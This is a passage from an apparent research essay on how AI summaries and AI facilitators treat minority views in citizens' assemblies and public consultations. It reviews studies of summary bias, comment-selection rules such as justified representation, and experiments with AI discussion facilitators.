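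People whose views were lost earliest are the hardest to identify, because they may never have voted against anything. Organisers therefore need members' opinions in writing before the discussion begins, as the researchers had for the Phoenix juries, and should also ask for their reasons. They can then look for each reason in the notes and the report. If one is missing, they can ask the person who gave it whether somebody answered it, whether they changed their mind or whether they never got to raise it. Only the last answer clearly indicates suppression. Organisers also need a second round of questions before the final vote to record views that members form during the event.

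Some dissenters will reject any summary that doesn't make their case sound convincing. They are entitled to an accurate account but not a persuasive one. If they and the drafter can't agree, they can write the summary themselves within a fixed length.

The French climate convention fails this test for most of its measures because members voted on them in blocks. Ireland's drugs assembly reported the numbers better, but its published count doesn't show whether the members who lost the cannabis vote would recognise their reasons in the report.

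## Minority views in AI summaries

An AI summary can omit a minority view even when its wording is unbiased. Suppose a council asks 1,000 residents whether it should replace its evening buses with minibuses that passengers book by phone. Most like the idea, a few hundred worry about the cost, and twelve office cleaners write that their shifts end an hour after the last minibus. A language model condenses the replies to "Residents broadly welcomed a more flexible service, although some had concerns about cost and reliability." The tone is balanced, but the summary omits the problem the cleaners raised.

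### Why rare positions drop out

A one-page summary has room for about ten points, and a writer who fills it with the most common ones will leave out a reason that 12 people gave. Merging similar comments saves space but can change their meaning. For example, if the model files the cleaners' point under "reliability", the council may respond by promising that minibuses will run on time.

Repetition also protects common views from mistakes. Suppose a model overlooks one comment in three at random. A point that only one person made has a one in three chance of being lost. A point that ten people made is lost only if the model overlooks all ten comments, and the chance of that is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. So even a model that treats every comment alike can lose mostly rare views.

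Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, noticed that people who thought their opinion was unusual often wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". They suggest that AI summarisers are more likely to miss such comments, though they did not test this separately.

Some comments never reach the summariser because many platforms filter or rank comments for civility. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, cite research finding that civility filters disproportionately flagged comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism.

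### How well 18 models represented minorities

Zhu and colleagues chose ten questions, on subjects including tariffs, refugees and tipping, and had a different group of 300 Americans write opinions on each. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5. They judged how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

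The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model as a judge. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, the judge predicts how that person would rate the summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then used it to grade summaries by 18 models, whose average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. The models differed by only about 0.02 on neutrality but by 0.05 to 0.1 on the other measures, so an organiser who compared them on neutrality would learn little about which one represents people best.

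To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the United States, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and also used software to find opinions whose content was unusual compared with others on the same side or theme.

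The summaries represented both kinds of minority less well. On tariffs, the gap between self-declared minorities and everyone else reached 0.08 for some models, while on the open question about AI it was about 0.02. For statistically unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. A randomly chosen group of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

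The two minorities were mostly different people. Of everyone in either set, only 9 or 10 per cent were in both, whereas two sets that each contained a random tenth of the participants would overlap by about 5 per cent. One self-declared dissenter wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which many others also thought. Another participant had the unusual opinion that tariffs helped to restart conversations about race, but did not feel like a minority. Another unusual response came from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary of how AI has changed people's lives can omit that response without being unfair to anyone, so leaving out something rare does not always suppress a view.

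Neither method directly identifies people on the less popular side of the tariff question, so the study does not separately measure how summaries treat the losing side of a vote. It does show how summaries treat people who feel outnumbered and people with unusual reasons.

### What a gap of 0.08 means

The researchers had extended the raters' 1-to-5 scale to run from −1 to 7 so that it could include comparisons between summaries. The judge's 0-to-1 scale covers those eight points, so a gap of 0.08 on it equals 0.64 of a point on the raters' original scale, and a gap of 0.02 equals 0.16 of a point.

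An average gap of 0.64 does not show whether a summary slightly underplayed the views of many people or completely omitted the views of a few. The gap could arise because two-thirds of the minority would rate a summary 3 where other people would rate it 4, as it mentions their view too briefly. It could also arise because a fifth of the minority would rate it 1 instead of 4, as their view is missing.

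The judge is also an imperfect substitute for the people themselves. Its scores for representativeness have a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. This was better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges, but the rank correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two new questions. The human raters also had not contributed to the summaries they rated, so they were assessing whether a summary of other people's opinions reflected their own.

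The random control cannot rule out bias in the judge. If the judge gives low scores to hesitant or oddly phrased opinions even when a summary covers them, its scores will show a gap that participants would not notice. Zhu and colleagues could test this by asking the self-declared minorities to rate the summaries.

Still, statistically unusual opinions scored lower than the rest with every model. The average gap across all ten questions was 0.036, and each model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. The 18 models ranged from a tiny one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-5. This suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily represent minorities better, though much stronger models have appeared since. The instructions may also have contributed to the gap, because the researchers asked for an "overall summary" and did not mention minority views.

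### Who gets left out of parliamentary summaries

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested whether summaries keep what each speaker said. They took 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006 and had five models summarise each debate in several ways. A separate model then reconstructed each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared this reconstruction with the original speech. Three people checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

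When models summarised a whole debate at once, they favoured speakers according to when they spoke. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and ignored many in the middle. The effect was weakest in GPT-5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly reduce it. The effect shrank when the models first summarised each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal) and then combined the results.

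But this stepwise method did not correct the other biases. Most of the models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said than of what other parties had. The summaries disadvantaged the other parties more by leaving out what they said than by misreporting it. Speakers of languages with less text online also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. Part of this language gap may come from the translations or from the software that compared texts across languages, which is less reliable for these languages.

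Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of order when they tested two models on written comments. (Enríquez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that order matters, but its test does not support that.) This result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding because they checked whether the summary credited each speaker with what they had said. If a model ignores a comment in the middle of a list but someone else makes the same point at the end, the summary still includes the point. A view that only one person expressed can be lost, so an assembly should have its AI system process each contribution separately before combining them.

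### Choosing people's own words

Organisers can avoid bad paraphrases by publishing a selection of participants' own comments. Pol.is does this by sorting participants into two to five groups that vote alike and looking for comments that every group supports. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, call this measure group-aware consensus, although "group-informed consensus" is now the usual name. If *A*₁ of the *N*₁ voters in group 1 agree with a comment, and so on for the other groups, its score is

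*C* = [(1 + *A*₁)/(2 + *N*₁)] × [(1 + *A*₂)/(2 + *N*₂)] × …

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half for a group that has not voted yet.

Suppose a town is discussing its park and the software finds a group of 98 people and a group of eight dog owners.

| Comment | Agree in the larger group | Agree among dog owners | Overall support | Group-informed consensus |
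|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban dogs | 94 of 98 | 0 of 8 | 89% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Improve the lighting | 69 of 98 | 6 of 8 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |
| Fence off a dog run | 9 of 98 | 8 of 8 | 16% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 |

A list of the most popular comments would begin with the ban. Group-informed consensus puts the lighting first, so the larger group can't present the ban as common ground. But it ranks the dog run, which the dog owners want, below even the ban. The formula keeps a minority's opposition from being ignored, but it does not get the minority's own demands into the report.

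Pol.is has a separate list for that purpose. It ranks comments by how likely a group's members are to agree, divided by how likely everyone else is to agree. For the dog run this ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, which would put it at the top of the dog owners' list. An organiser who publishes only the consensus list would still leave the dog run out.

This also depends on the software putting the dog owners in a group of their own. It creates at most five groups, so it may merge a small minority into a larger group that votes similarly on most other issues.

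Some views disappear even earlier. In the version that Small and colleagues describe, the platform shows comments in a partly random order that favours those with more support. The probability of showing a comment depends on the square of its share of "agree" votes, so a comment with 80 per cent agreement is 16 times as likely to appear next as an otherwise similar one with 20 per cent. The formula also favours new comments and those that divide opinion, which partly offsets this.

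Moderators also remove comments. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, close to 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 200 comments. Moderators removed comments that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software excluded people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 comments and 1,238 participants. The consultation found broad support for liability insurance among both supporters and opponents of Uber, but the analysis left out about half the comments. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform relies on moderators to remove comments without bias.

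### What justified representation guarantees

Justified representation, the principle that De and colleagues used to audit questions for expert panels, gives sizeable minorities a firmer guarantee. When *n* people vote on comments and organisers publish *k* of them, it requires that any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same comment include someone who approves of a published one.

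Revel and colleagues illustrate the need for such a rule with an example in which 100 people choose ten comments. Sixty approve of one set of ten, and the other 40 approve of a completely different set. If the organisers publish the ten most popular comments, all ten come from the majority's set and the minority gets none of theirs. Justified representation forbids this, because 40 is more than 100/10. But it requires only one comment from the minority's set, whereas a proportional list would contain four.

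Groups smaller than *n*/*k* have no guarantee. If the council with the minibuses published eight of its 1,000 replies, a group would need 125 members to be sure of representation. The council would have to publish 84 replies to guarantee the 12 cleaners a place.

Revel and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta, applied the rule to comments by about 600 Americans on campus protests and the right to assemble. They chose eight comments for each of ten questions. When they picked the comments with the most approvals, 18 per cent of participants approved of none of the eight, and adding the rule cut this to 5 per cent. They also tried bridging, a method designed to find common ground, which ranks each comment by its approval rate in the political group that likes it least. Bridging alone left 15 per cent of participants without a comment they approved of, and adding the rule cut this to 4 per cent.

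Without the rule, the lists scored only 5 or 6 per cent higher on approvals or bridging. However, each participant had voted on just a few comments, and a model predicted the rest of their votes. The votes of people with unusual opinions are probably the hardest to predict, so these figures may be least accurate for the people the rule is meant to help.

### A comparison of selection rules

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several rules on the same protest data and found that none was best on every measure. One or two very popular comments can satisfy the basic rule, which leaves the organisers free to fill the rest of the list however they like. A stricter rule in the comparison, balanced justified representation, addresses this by assigning every participant to one of the published comments, with about the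 same number of people for each. The paper's own version, DiverseBJR, also tries to avoid selecting comments that attract almost the same votes as each other.

| Rule | What it protects | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | The points most people like | Any group that the majority outvotes |
| Bridging | Points acceptable to every political group | Demands that only one group supports |
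| Diversity | Comments with unusual patterns of votes | A fair share of the list for large groups |
| Justified representation | Some presence for every like-minded group above the threshold | Smaller groups, and proportionality |
| Balanced justified representation | A more even share of the list | Smaller groups, and variety |
| DiverseBJR | An even share with less repetition | Smaller groups |

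On the two most controversial questions, DiverseBJR generally left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had two or three comments. Choosing the most approved comments did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. With longer lists, the diversity rule could represent more people than basic or balanced justified representation.

Two questions are a narrow basis for choosing a rule. Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly and found similar patterns, but each of those groups had only five opinions to choose from. They also point out that a very new and unpopular opinion can be left off the list under any version of justified representation. That opinion may contain an objection nobody else has thought of, so an assembly could reserve a few places for unusual comments and label them as such.

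Quoting selected comments has drawbacks that these measures do not capture. A comment in someone's own words may be muddled, or may make sense only to people who know the background. A list of eight quotations also cannot explain how several comments fit together, as a summary can.

### The consultation in Bowling Green

One of the largest civic uses of AI summaries took place in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, the county asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Apolitical's account for public officials, *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*, explains that residents posted ideas and voted on them through Pol.is. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then used the Gemini model to group the ideas by theme, highlight the most prominent ones and measure how much agreement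 each received.

Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas, nearly 8,000 participants and more than a million votes, and describes the exercise as the largest town hall in American history. These figures show high participation, but not what happened to dissent. With a million votes, the average participant voted on about 125 ideas, roughly 3 per cent of the total, and the average idea received about 250 votes. If 1 per cent of participants shared an unusual need, only two or three of them would typically have voted on an idea that met it, so the idea could appear to have almost no support.

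Sensemaker measures disagreement, which is better than reporting only what people liked. But Jigsaw's guide to the tool describes the output as topics, themes and "areas of alignment". PBS's *3 ways Americans are trying to overcome polarization* mentions tensions between urban and rural residents among the area's challenges, so the choice of headings matters there. A county-wide figure of 70 per cent support could hide opposition from most rural residents. Publishing the results by opinion group, which Pol.is can do, would reveal some of these splits.

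### Letting participants correct the summary

Enríquez and colleagues say that people should validate AI-generated content and that participants should have a way to flag misrepresentation. Experiments with the Habermas Machine are partial evidence that this helps, since critiques made its statements more popular and moved them towards the minority's views. But the experiments did not measure whether the revisions restored reasons missing from the drafts. The groups also had only about five people each. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, a model that summarises the critiques can omit a rare correction just as it omitted the original comment.

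Organisers can avoid this by showing each participant the sentence that is supposed to cover their comment and asking whether it does. If the participant says no, the system or a member of staff has to change the sentence, add the missing point, or publish the objection beside the summary. This takes the cleaners a minute, and they don't have to search a long report for their own comments.

Organisers should test such a procedure. They could let a random half of the participants correct the draft, revise it using only those corrections, and ask everyone to rate both versions. The test should mainly check whether people whose views were missing from the draft recognise them in the revision. Average approval might hardly change, because most people's views were already in the draft.

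### Applying the suppression test

The AI summaries that Zhu and colleagues studied probably fail the suppression test for some participants, because minorities scored lower with every model. However, nobody asked those participants whether they recognised their views in the summaries. Omitting a view to save space does not answer it, so the omission counts as suppression unless the discussion had already dealt with the point. The researchers also told the models to leave out the number of participants and use percentages for any statistics. Percentages are adequate if the reader knows the total, but a phrase like "some participants" is too vague.

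A published list of comments with their vote counts can represent people better than a summary does, but only if it includes their reasons. Publishing the full set of comments helps researchers and journalists, but a politician with 3,940 ideas to read will still rely on the short version.

Checking a random sample of participants would miss most of these failures. If 12 people in 1,000 share a view, a random check of 50 participants will include fewer than one of them on average. Organisers therefore need to look for rare views deliberately. Because the two minorities in Zhu and colleagues' study barely overlapped, organisers should invite both people who say they are in the minority and people whose comments the software finds unusual. They should also include people who voted against the most popular proposals, because both methods could miss them.

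## AI facilitators in live discussion: quiet members, dissent and early agreement

A summary can include only what somebody said. If the one office cleaner at a table never mentions when the last minibus leaves, even a perfect summary will omit it. A facilitator can prevent this while people are still talking by inviting quiet members to speak, asking for objections or slowing down a group that agrees too soon. Several recent experiments have tested whether AI systems can do the same.

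### What each member alone knows

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that its members hold separately. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose among three candidates for a university post. The groups knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Everyone saw the ratings for four qualities, such as publications and citations. Each member also saw ratings for two more qualities, such as teaching and mentorship, that the others could not see.

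| Who saw the ratings | Exceptional ratings for A | Exceptional ratings for B | Exceptional ratings for C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only member 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only member 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only member 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, member 2 sees three for B, and member 3 sees three for C, so each starts with a different favourite. They can discover that A is best only by sharing what they know.

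Groups often fail at such tasks. They spend much of their time on facts everyone already knows, quiet members keep what they know to themselves, and the group settles on an early favourite. Assemblies have the same problem when only one member at a table has relevant experience, such as running a farm or being in prison.

### More correct decisions

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online and put them in 138 groups, which discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private AI assistant. As new messages arrived, GPT-5 scored how helpful three interventions would be: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by arguing for a different candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, the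 model wrote a short message to carry out that intervention. It knew the candidates' ratings only if they came up in the chat.

All three members chose A in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 per cent), compared with 26 of 46 groups with the shared facilitator (56.5 per cent) and the same number with private assistants. Groups with AI help also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a choice. Their participation was no more equal, though. In every condition, words were divided about as unequally as if the three members had written 48, 33 and 19 per cent of them.

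The paper's breakdown gives only limited support to the explanation that the AI brought out hidden facts. For each group, the researchers counted how many members had seen enough by the end to work out that A was best. All three members had seen enough in 33 per cent of groups without a facilitator and 34 per cent of groups with AI help. Groups with the shared facilitator did better on this measure (19 of 46) than groups with private assistants (12 of 46), but both made the same number of correct decisions.

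Most of the difference came from how groups voted on what they knew. Among groups where no more than one member had enough information, 6 of 28 without a facilitator voted unanimously for A, compared with 25 of 56 with AI help. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private assistants may have helped groups act correctly on limited knowledge. The other two members might sensibly have trusted the one who knew most, or they might just have gone along.

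The scoring makes these explanations hard to separate. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and each member then earned a $1.50 bonus. The odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were more than four times as high with either kind of AI help as without it. A facilitator that makes groups more likely to agree will raise the number of unanimous correct votes even if it does not improve their judgement.

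The shared facilitator's instructions also listed which member held information on which qualities, so it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. An assembly's facilitator doesn't know in advance who has relevant experience. The experiment tested the summaries, nudges and devil's advocate messages only in combination, so any one of them could have produced most of the effect.

### More facts but no better decisions

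*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Taken together, the 30 facts provided made Eldoron clearly the best choice, but each member received only some of them, and those favoured Myloria. Groups had ten minutes to discuss. Some had no facilitator, some saw a written reminder to share information, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted a message every 90 seconds.

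GPT-4o did get people to contribute more. Groups with it mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of its groups, compared with 39 per cent of groups without a facilitator and 47 per cent with a human one. It addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators. Some participants appreciated the reminder to speak, but one felt "singled out", and groups rated GPT-4o more distracting than the human facilitators.

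The extra facts did not improve the decisions. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23 per cent chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of those without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the GPT-4o groups had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen Eldoron. They seemed to give more weight to information about Myloria, the city everyone had initially preferred. In 254 of the 281 groups, all five members reported the same decision, so apparent agreement was not evidence that a group had chosen well.

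Several design differences could explain why Córdova and colleagues had better results. Their hiring groups began with three different favourites, and one member already preferred the right candidate. In the city task, everyone began with the same wrong favourite, so nobody had a reason to challenge it. The hiring groups also had an exact rule for comparing candidates, while the city groups had to judge how much a humid climate matters. In the hiring groups, GPT-5 chose when to intervene and sometimes argued against the group's favourite. The city groups had GPT-4o, an older model, which wrote on a timer and mainly collected facts. Alsobay and colleagues also counted a majority decision as the group's choice, so their results could not improve just because more groups became unanimous.

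Of these differences, members' starting opinions probably matter most for assemblies. If one-sided news coverage has given nearly everyone the same first impression, getting each member to speak may produce many versions of the same opinion.

### Agreement where no answer is correct

In the hiring task, more agreement was welcome if it was agreement on A, the correct answer. An assembly on cannabis law has no correct answer to check against. If its members send 60 per cent more messages of agreement, they may have persuaded one another or stopped objecting. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help with questions that have no correct answer. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although they appeared to shift money away from one charity.

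Researchers can get some idea of what agreement means by reading the transcript. Suppose a member objects that the plan would close a rural clinic. If the next three replies are "sounds good", nobody has answered the objection. The agreement is more credible if someone explains how the clinic would stay open and the member then agrees. Counting messages of agreement does not distinguish these cases, so organisers would still have to ask members in private what they support and what they still dispute.

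A facilitator optimised for pleasant discussion may be particularly bad at questioning early agreement. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own facilitation rules, 53 in all, from recorded discussions and participants' feedback. Many were about when to stay silent, and some barred it from rechecking agreements the group had already made. When the researchers tried it with 154 new groups, it took 25 per cent fewer turns than facilitators with hand-written instructions. Participants also reported less friction, at 1.42 on a five-point scale compared with 1.60.

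But Liu and colleagues found that the new rules sometimes led the facilitator to accept rapid consensus that their AI judge would have questioned. Asking a satisfied group whether it has overlooked something causes friction, so a facilitator can get a low friction score by failing to ask as well as by being tactful. The comparison is also imperfect because the two facilitators worked with different participants in separate studies, and participants in the second study expected less of AI from the start.

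### Reflection before discussion

An AI system can also help people prepare for a discussion. Revel's experiment on self-reflection compared three ways of spending seven minutes before a text discussion in groups of three. Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how someone on the other side might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. They then discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

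The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on discussion quality, which means that about 62 per cent of them scored above the typical video group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The quality index rewards justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and trying to build consensus, so a group can score higher partly because its members want to agree. The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. However, the researchers compared the scores with another model's and had people check a sample of 108 messages.

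The benefit rose to 0.38 in groups that included both supporters and opponents of the policy. The researchers found no benefit in the 88 groups without opposing opinions, though with so few groups divided among three conditions, they could have missed a modest effect. Imagining an opponent's reasons does not seem to have made up for the lack of a real opponent in these groups, which are the most likely to agree too early.

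The chatbot also led people to reconsider earlier. About 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video, but by the end opinions had moved about equally far in both conditions. During the discussion, the gap between a group's two most extreme members narrowed by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in groups that had used the chatbot and by 0.37 in groups that had watched the video. Because participants had at least considered the opposing case before they converged, their agreement is easier to trust than agreement in an unprepared group.

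### Stanford's automated moderator

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform has been used in much more realistic settings than any of these chat systems. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the platform's creators hoped to have hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, and could not have trained enough human moderators for that many. By December 2025 the platform had hosted 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants each. The largest, on bullying in virtual worlds, had 7,863 participants in 890 rooms.

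The platform mostly manages turns through a visible queue, though anyone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds. Gelauff and colleagues also tried weighting the queue to make participation more equal. The weighted queue did this slightly better, but the simple queue was preferred in early trials because people could see how it worked.

If somebody has not spoken for about three minutes, a prompt appears on their screen. Some prompts are about neglected arguments, and others address the participant by name. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) gives an example of another kind, which asks what someone who disagrees with the participant would say. Because these prompts are private, they avoid the embarrassment in front of the group that some people felt in the city experiment. If the whole room falls silent for 20 seconds, everyone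 receives a prompt.

The platform gives less protection against closing a topic too soon. Any participant can press a "Move On" button, which privately polls the others on whether they are ready for the next topic. The group moves on if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two votes. Two people in a group of ten can end the topic if only three respond. Anyone already in the queue may still speak, but a hesitant member who has not joined it loses the chance. Organisers could reduce this risk by asking whether anyone has a new point before the topic closes.

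Comparisons with human moderators are encouraging. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) reported that a Japanese deliberative poll on the platform performed about as well as an earlier face-to-face one on a similar topic. The Finnish comparison is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned participants to human moderators, in person or online, or to the automated platform. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* reported that participants learned in all three formats. Their opinions on drug policy and fuel taxes also moved in the same direction and became less polarised, with only slight differences in the amount of change. A randomised trial in Nepal, which used audio without video, produced mostly similar results.

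These trials suggest that a deliberative poll can reach much the same overall result without human moderators. They are less informative about rare objections. If one person in a group of ten knows why a policy would fail in remote villages and never says so, average opinion may look the same whether the moderator is human or automated. Deliberative polls also don't ask for a joint decision, so an automated moderator has to deal with less premature agreement than it would in an assembly.

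### Devil's advocates

A group with no dissenters can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against its preferred option, whatever that person believes. But the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that role-played dissent works less well than sincere dissent. People who heard from someone who sincerely held a minority position came up with more and better solutions than people who heard from an assigned devil's advocate. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. A sincere dissenter risks being disliked and may not give way, so the others have to take the objection seriously rather than wait for it to end, as they can with a role-player.

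An AI devil's advocate is open to the same objection, since everybody knows it has no stake in the outcome. But no member has to take on an unpopular role, and the system can challenge the group at every table. In a 2024 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had language models play devil's advocate for groups making decisions with advice from another AI system. They found some evidence that arguing against the advising system's recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it.

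In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, 76 per cent of participants with the shared facilitator and 56 per cent of those with private assistants saw at least one devil's advocate message. Messages of agreement still became more common. Groups may have considered the challenge and answered it, or they may have treated it as a formality before voting. Testing the facilitator without the devil's advocate would help to show which. Neither experiment compared the AI with a sincere human dissenter, so neither tests whether Nemeth's finding applies to machines.

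An AI devil's advocate in an assembly would also influence what members discuss. In the hiring experiment, the model had instructions to pick a rival candidate and give strong reasons for choosing that person. With only two rivals, this choice matters little. On housing policy, the model might choose from a dozen objections, and the one it picks takes up time that a member's own objection might have needed. If it always picks the objection most common in its training data, members at every table will hear the same one.

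A safer design would start from objections that members sincerely hold. Members could write down their doubts privately before a vote, and the AI facilitator could read one out without naming its author, who could then decide whether to defend it openly. In a group of three, the others would probably guess who wrote it, so this would work better in larger groups or with objections collected from the whole assembly.

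### Short chats among strangers

The experiments with language models that join or prepare a discussion all used text chats among paid strangers. The typical hiring discussion lasted 7.7 minutes and had about 26 messages averaging eight words. Deliberative polls also pay strangers, but the Finnish participants on Stanford's platform talked aloud, questioned experts and had nearly six hours of scheduled discussion. The AI systems that intervene most have therefore had the least realistic tests. Stanford's platform, which has the best record among the public, does little more than manage turns and send prompts.

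A few minutes is too short to show how people get used to a facilitator. A nudge that first persuades a shy member to speak may only irritate them by the twentieth time. Assembly members also get to know one another over several weekends, which may make them more willing to disagree or more reluctant to upset people they now like. An AI facilitator could become useful background help, or members could come to depend on it to notice who has not spoken.

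Anonymity is another limitation. Participants went by colours in the city experiment and by animal names in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Parisi and colleagues. This partly hides gender, race, age and accent, which can affect who speaks and whose arguments others take seriously, so these experiments cannot show whether an AI facilitator helps someone whom the rest of the group tends to ignore. The experiments also do not show how the AI compares with a skilled human facilitator, because Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators and those in the city experiment had no training.

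Assemblies could study some of this themselves, even on questions with no correct answer. Before a session, each member would privately write down one fact or objection that the others might not know. Organisers would randomly assign an AI facilitator to some tables and a trained human one to others, then check which of these points came up and whether anyone responded to them. A few weeks later, they would ask each member whether the group had dealt with their point, to find out whether those who said nothing more were satisfied or had given up.

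## Who answers for an AI facilitator

If a facilitator ignores an objection or misreports a vote, someone has to correct this. Members can hold a facilitator to account if they can find out what instructions it had, contest what it did and replace it.

Suppose a human facilitator keeps interrupting a farmer who opposes a rewilding scheme. The farmer can ask what instructions the facilitator received and compare them with published rules such as Involve's. She can object on the spot, in front of people who saw it, or complain to the chair. If she is right, the secretariat can send a different facilitator the next morning, and the other tables can carry on.

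These powers often fall short. A facilitator may give a false reason, and the organisers of Ireland's drugs assembly apparently never considered a request from some members for another vote on cannabis. But members at least know whom to ask, and that person usually has the authority to act.

### When a company supplies the facilitator

An AI facilitator's behaviour depends on the organisers' instructions, any further instructions from the supplier, and the model's training. Organisers can publish only the instructions they have, and even complete instructions may reveal little about how the facilitator will behave. In the charity experiment, the researchers told the AI facilitators to stay neutral, so nobody who read the instructions would have expected one charity to receive less money.

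Tessler and colleagues concede that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They want designers to build rules of fairness into the system and keep checking the model's internal workings. Anyone can already check the Habermas Machine's rule for counting rankings, but it is much harder to check how its reward model predicts a ranking from someone's paragraph.

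Contesting an AI facilitator's conduct is also hard, because the organisers may be unable to investigate a complaint. Weinberg describes a common pattern in which public bodies with few technical staff write loose specifications and suppliers interpret them liberally. The public bodies then waive or rarely use their right to audit the algorithm.

There may sometimes be no special contract. Beacock and Saltz (2025) interviewed 22 facilitators on six continents for *Facilitation in the AI Era*, a study for Google's Jigsaw. Some were experimenting with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some used AI to summarise participants' questions during events. If a member's point disappears from such a summary, the facilitator can restore it but probably can't find out why it disappeared.

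Replacing the system may disrupt every table at once. Weinberg also warns that suppliers can discontinue a product or change how it behaves without asking. An update can therefore amount to replacing the facilitator. Ireland's biodiversity assembly lasted from May to January, long enough for a system that passed its tests before the first meeting to behave differently by the last. Organisers can prevent this by using a fixed version, preferably one they can run themselves.

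The organisers should answer to members for whatever an AI facilitator does, because they chose it and members have no agreement with the supplier. To do this, they need a contract that gives them the supplier's instructions, notice of updates, and the right to test the system and stop using it.

### The objection that AI makes deliberation less democratic

In *Emancipation cannot be programmed*, Alnemr (2020) starts from the premise that experts design and run organised deliberation, so the discussion can be good without being democratic. Alnemr argues that software then takes over the facilitator's role, although citizens cannot scrutinise it and its developers did not follow democratic ideals. The paper concludes that such systems should be designed and used more democratically.

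The premise about experts counts equally against assemblies with human facilitators. The premise about scrutiny is a stronger objection to AI, but it applies to some systems more than others. Enríquez and colleagues point out that Pol.is publishes its code, and that communities can audit Deliberation.io and adapt it to their needs. But if open software sends members' comments to a company's closed model, the most important part of the system is still hidden.

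Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises a more radical objection by Oleart and Palomo Hernández. They argue that "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can fix political problems, takes the conflict out of politics and bypasses the organisations that link citizens to government.

On this view, mini-publics are weak mainly because their members take part as individuals, with no union, party or movement behind them to make a government listen. AI makes discussions cheaper, faster and larger but doesn't fix that weakness, so a government could boast of thousands of participants and still ignore them. AI also gives technology companies a role in the process.

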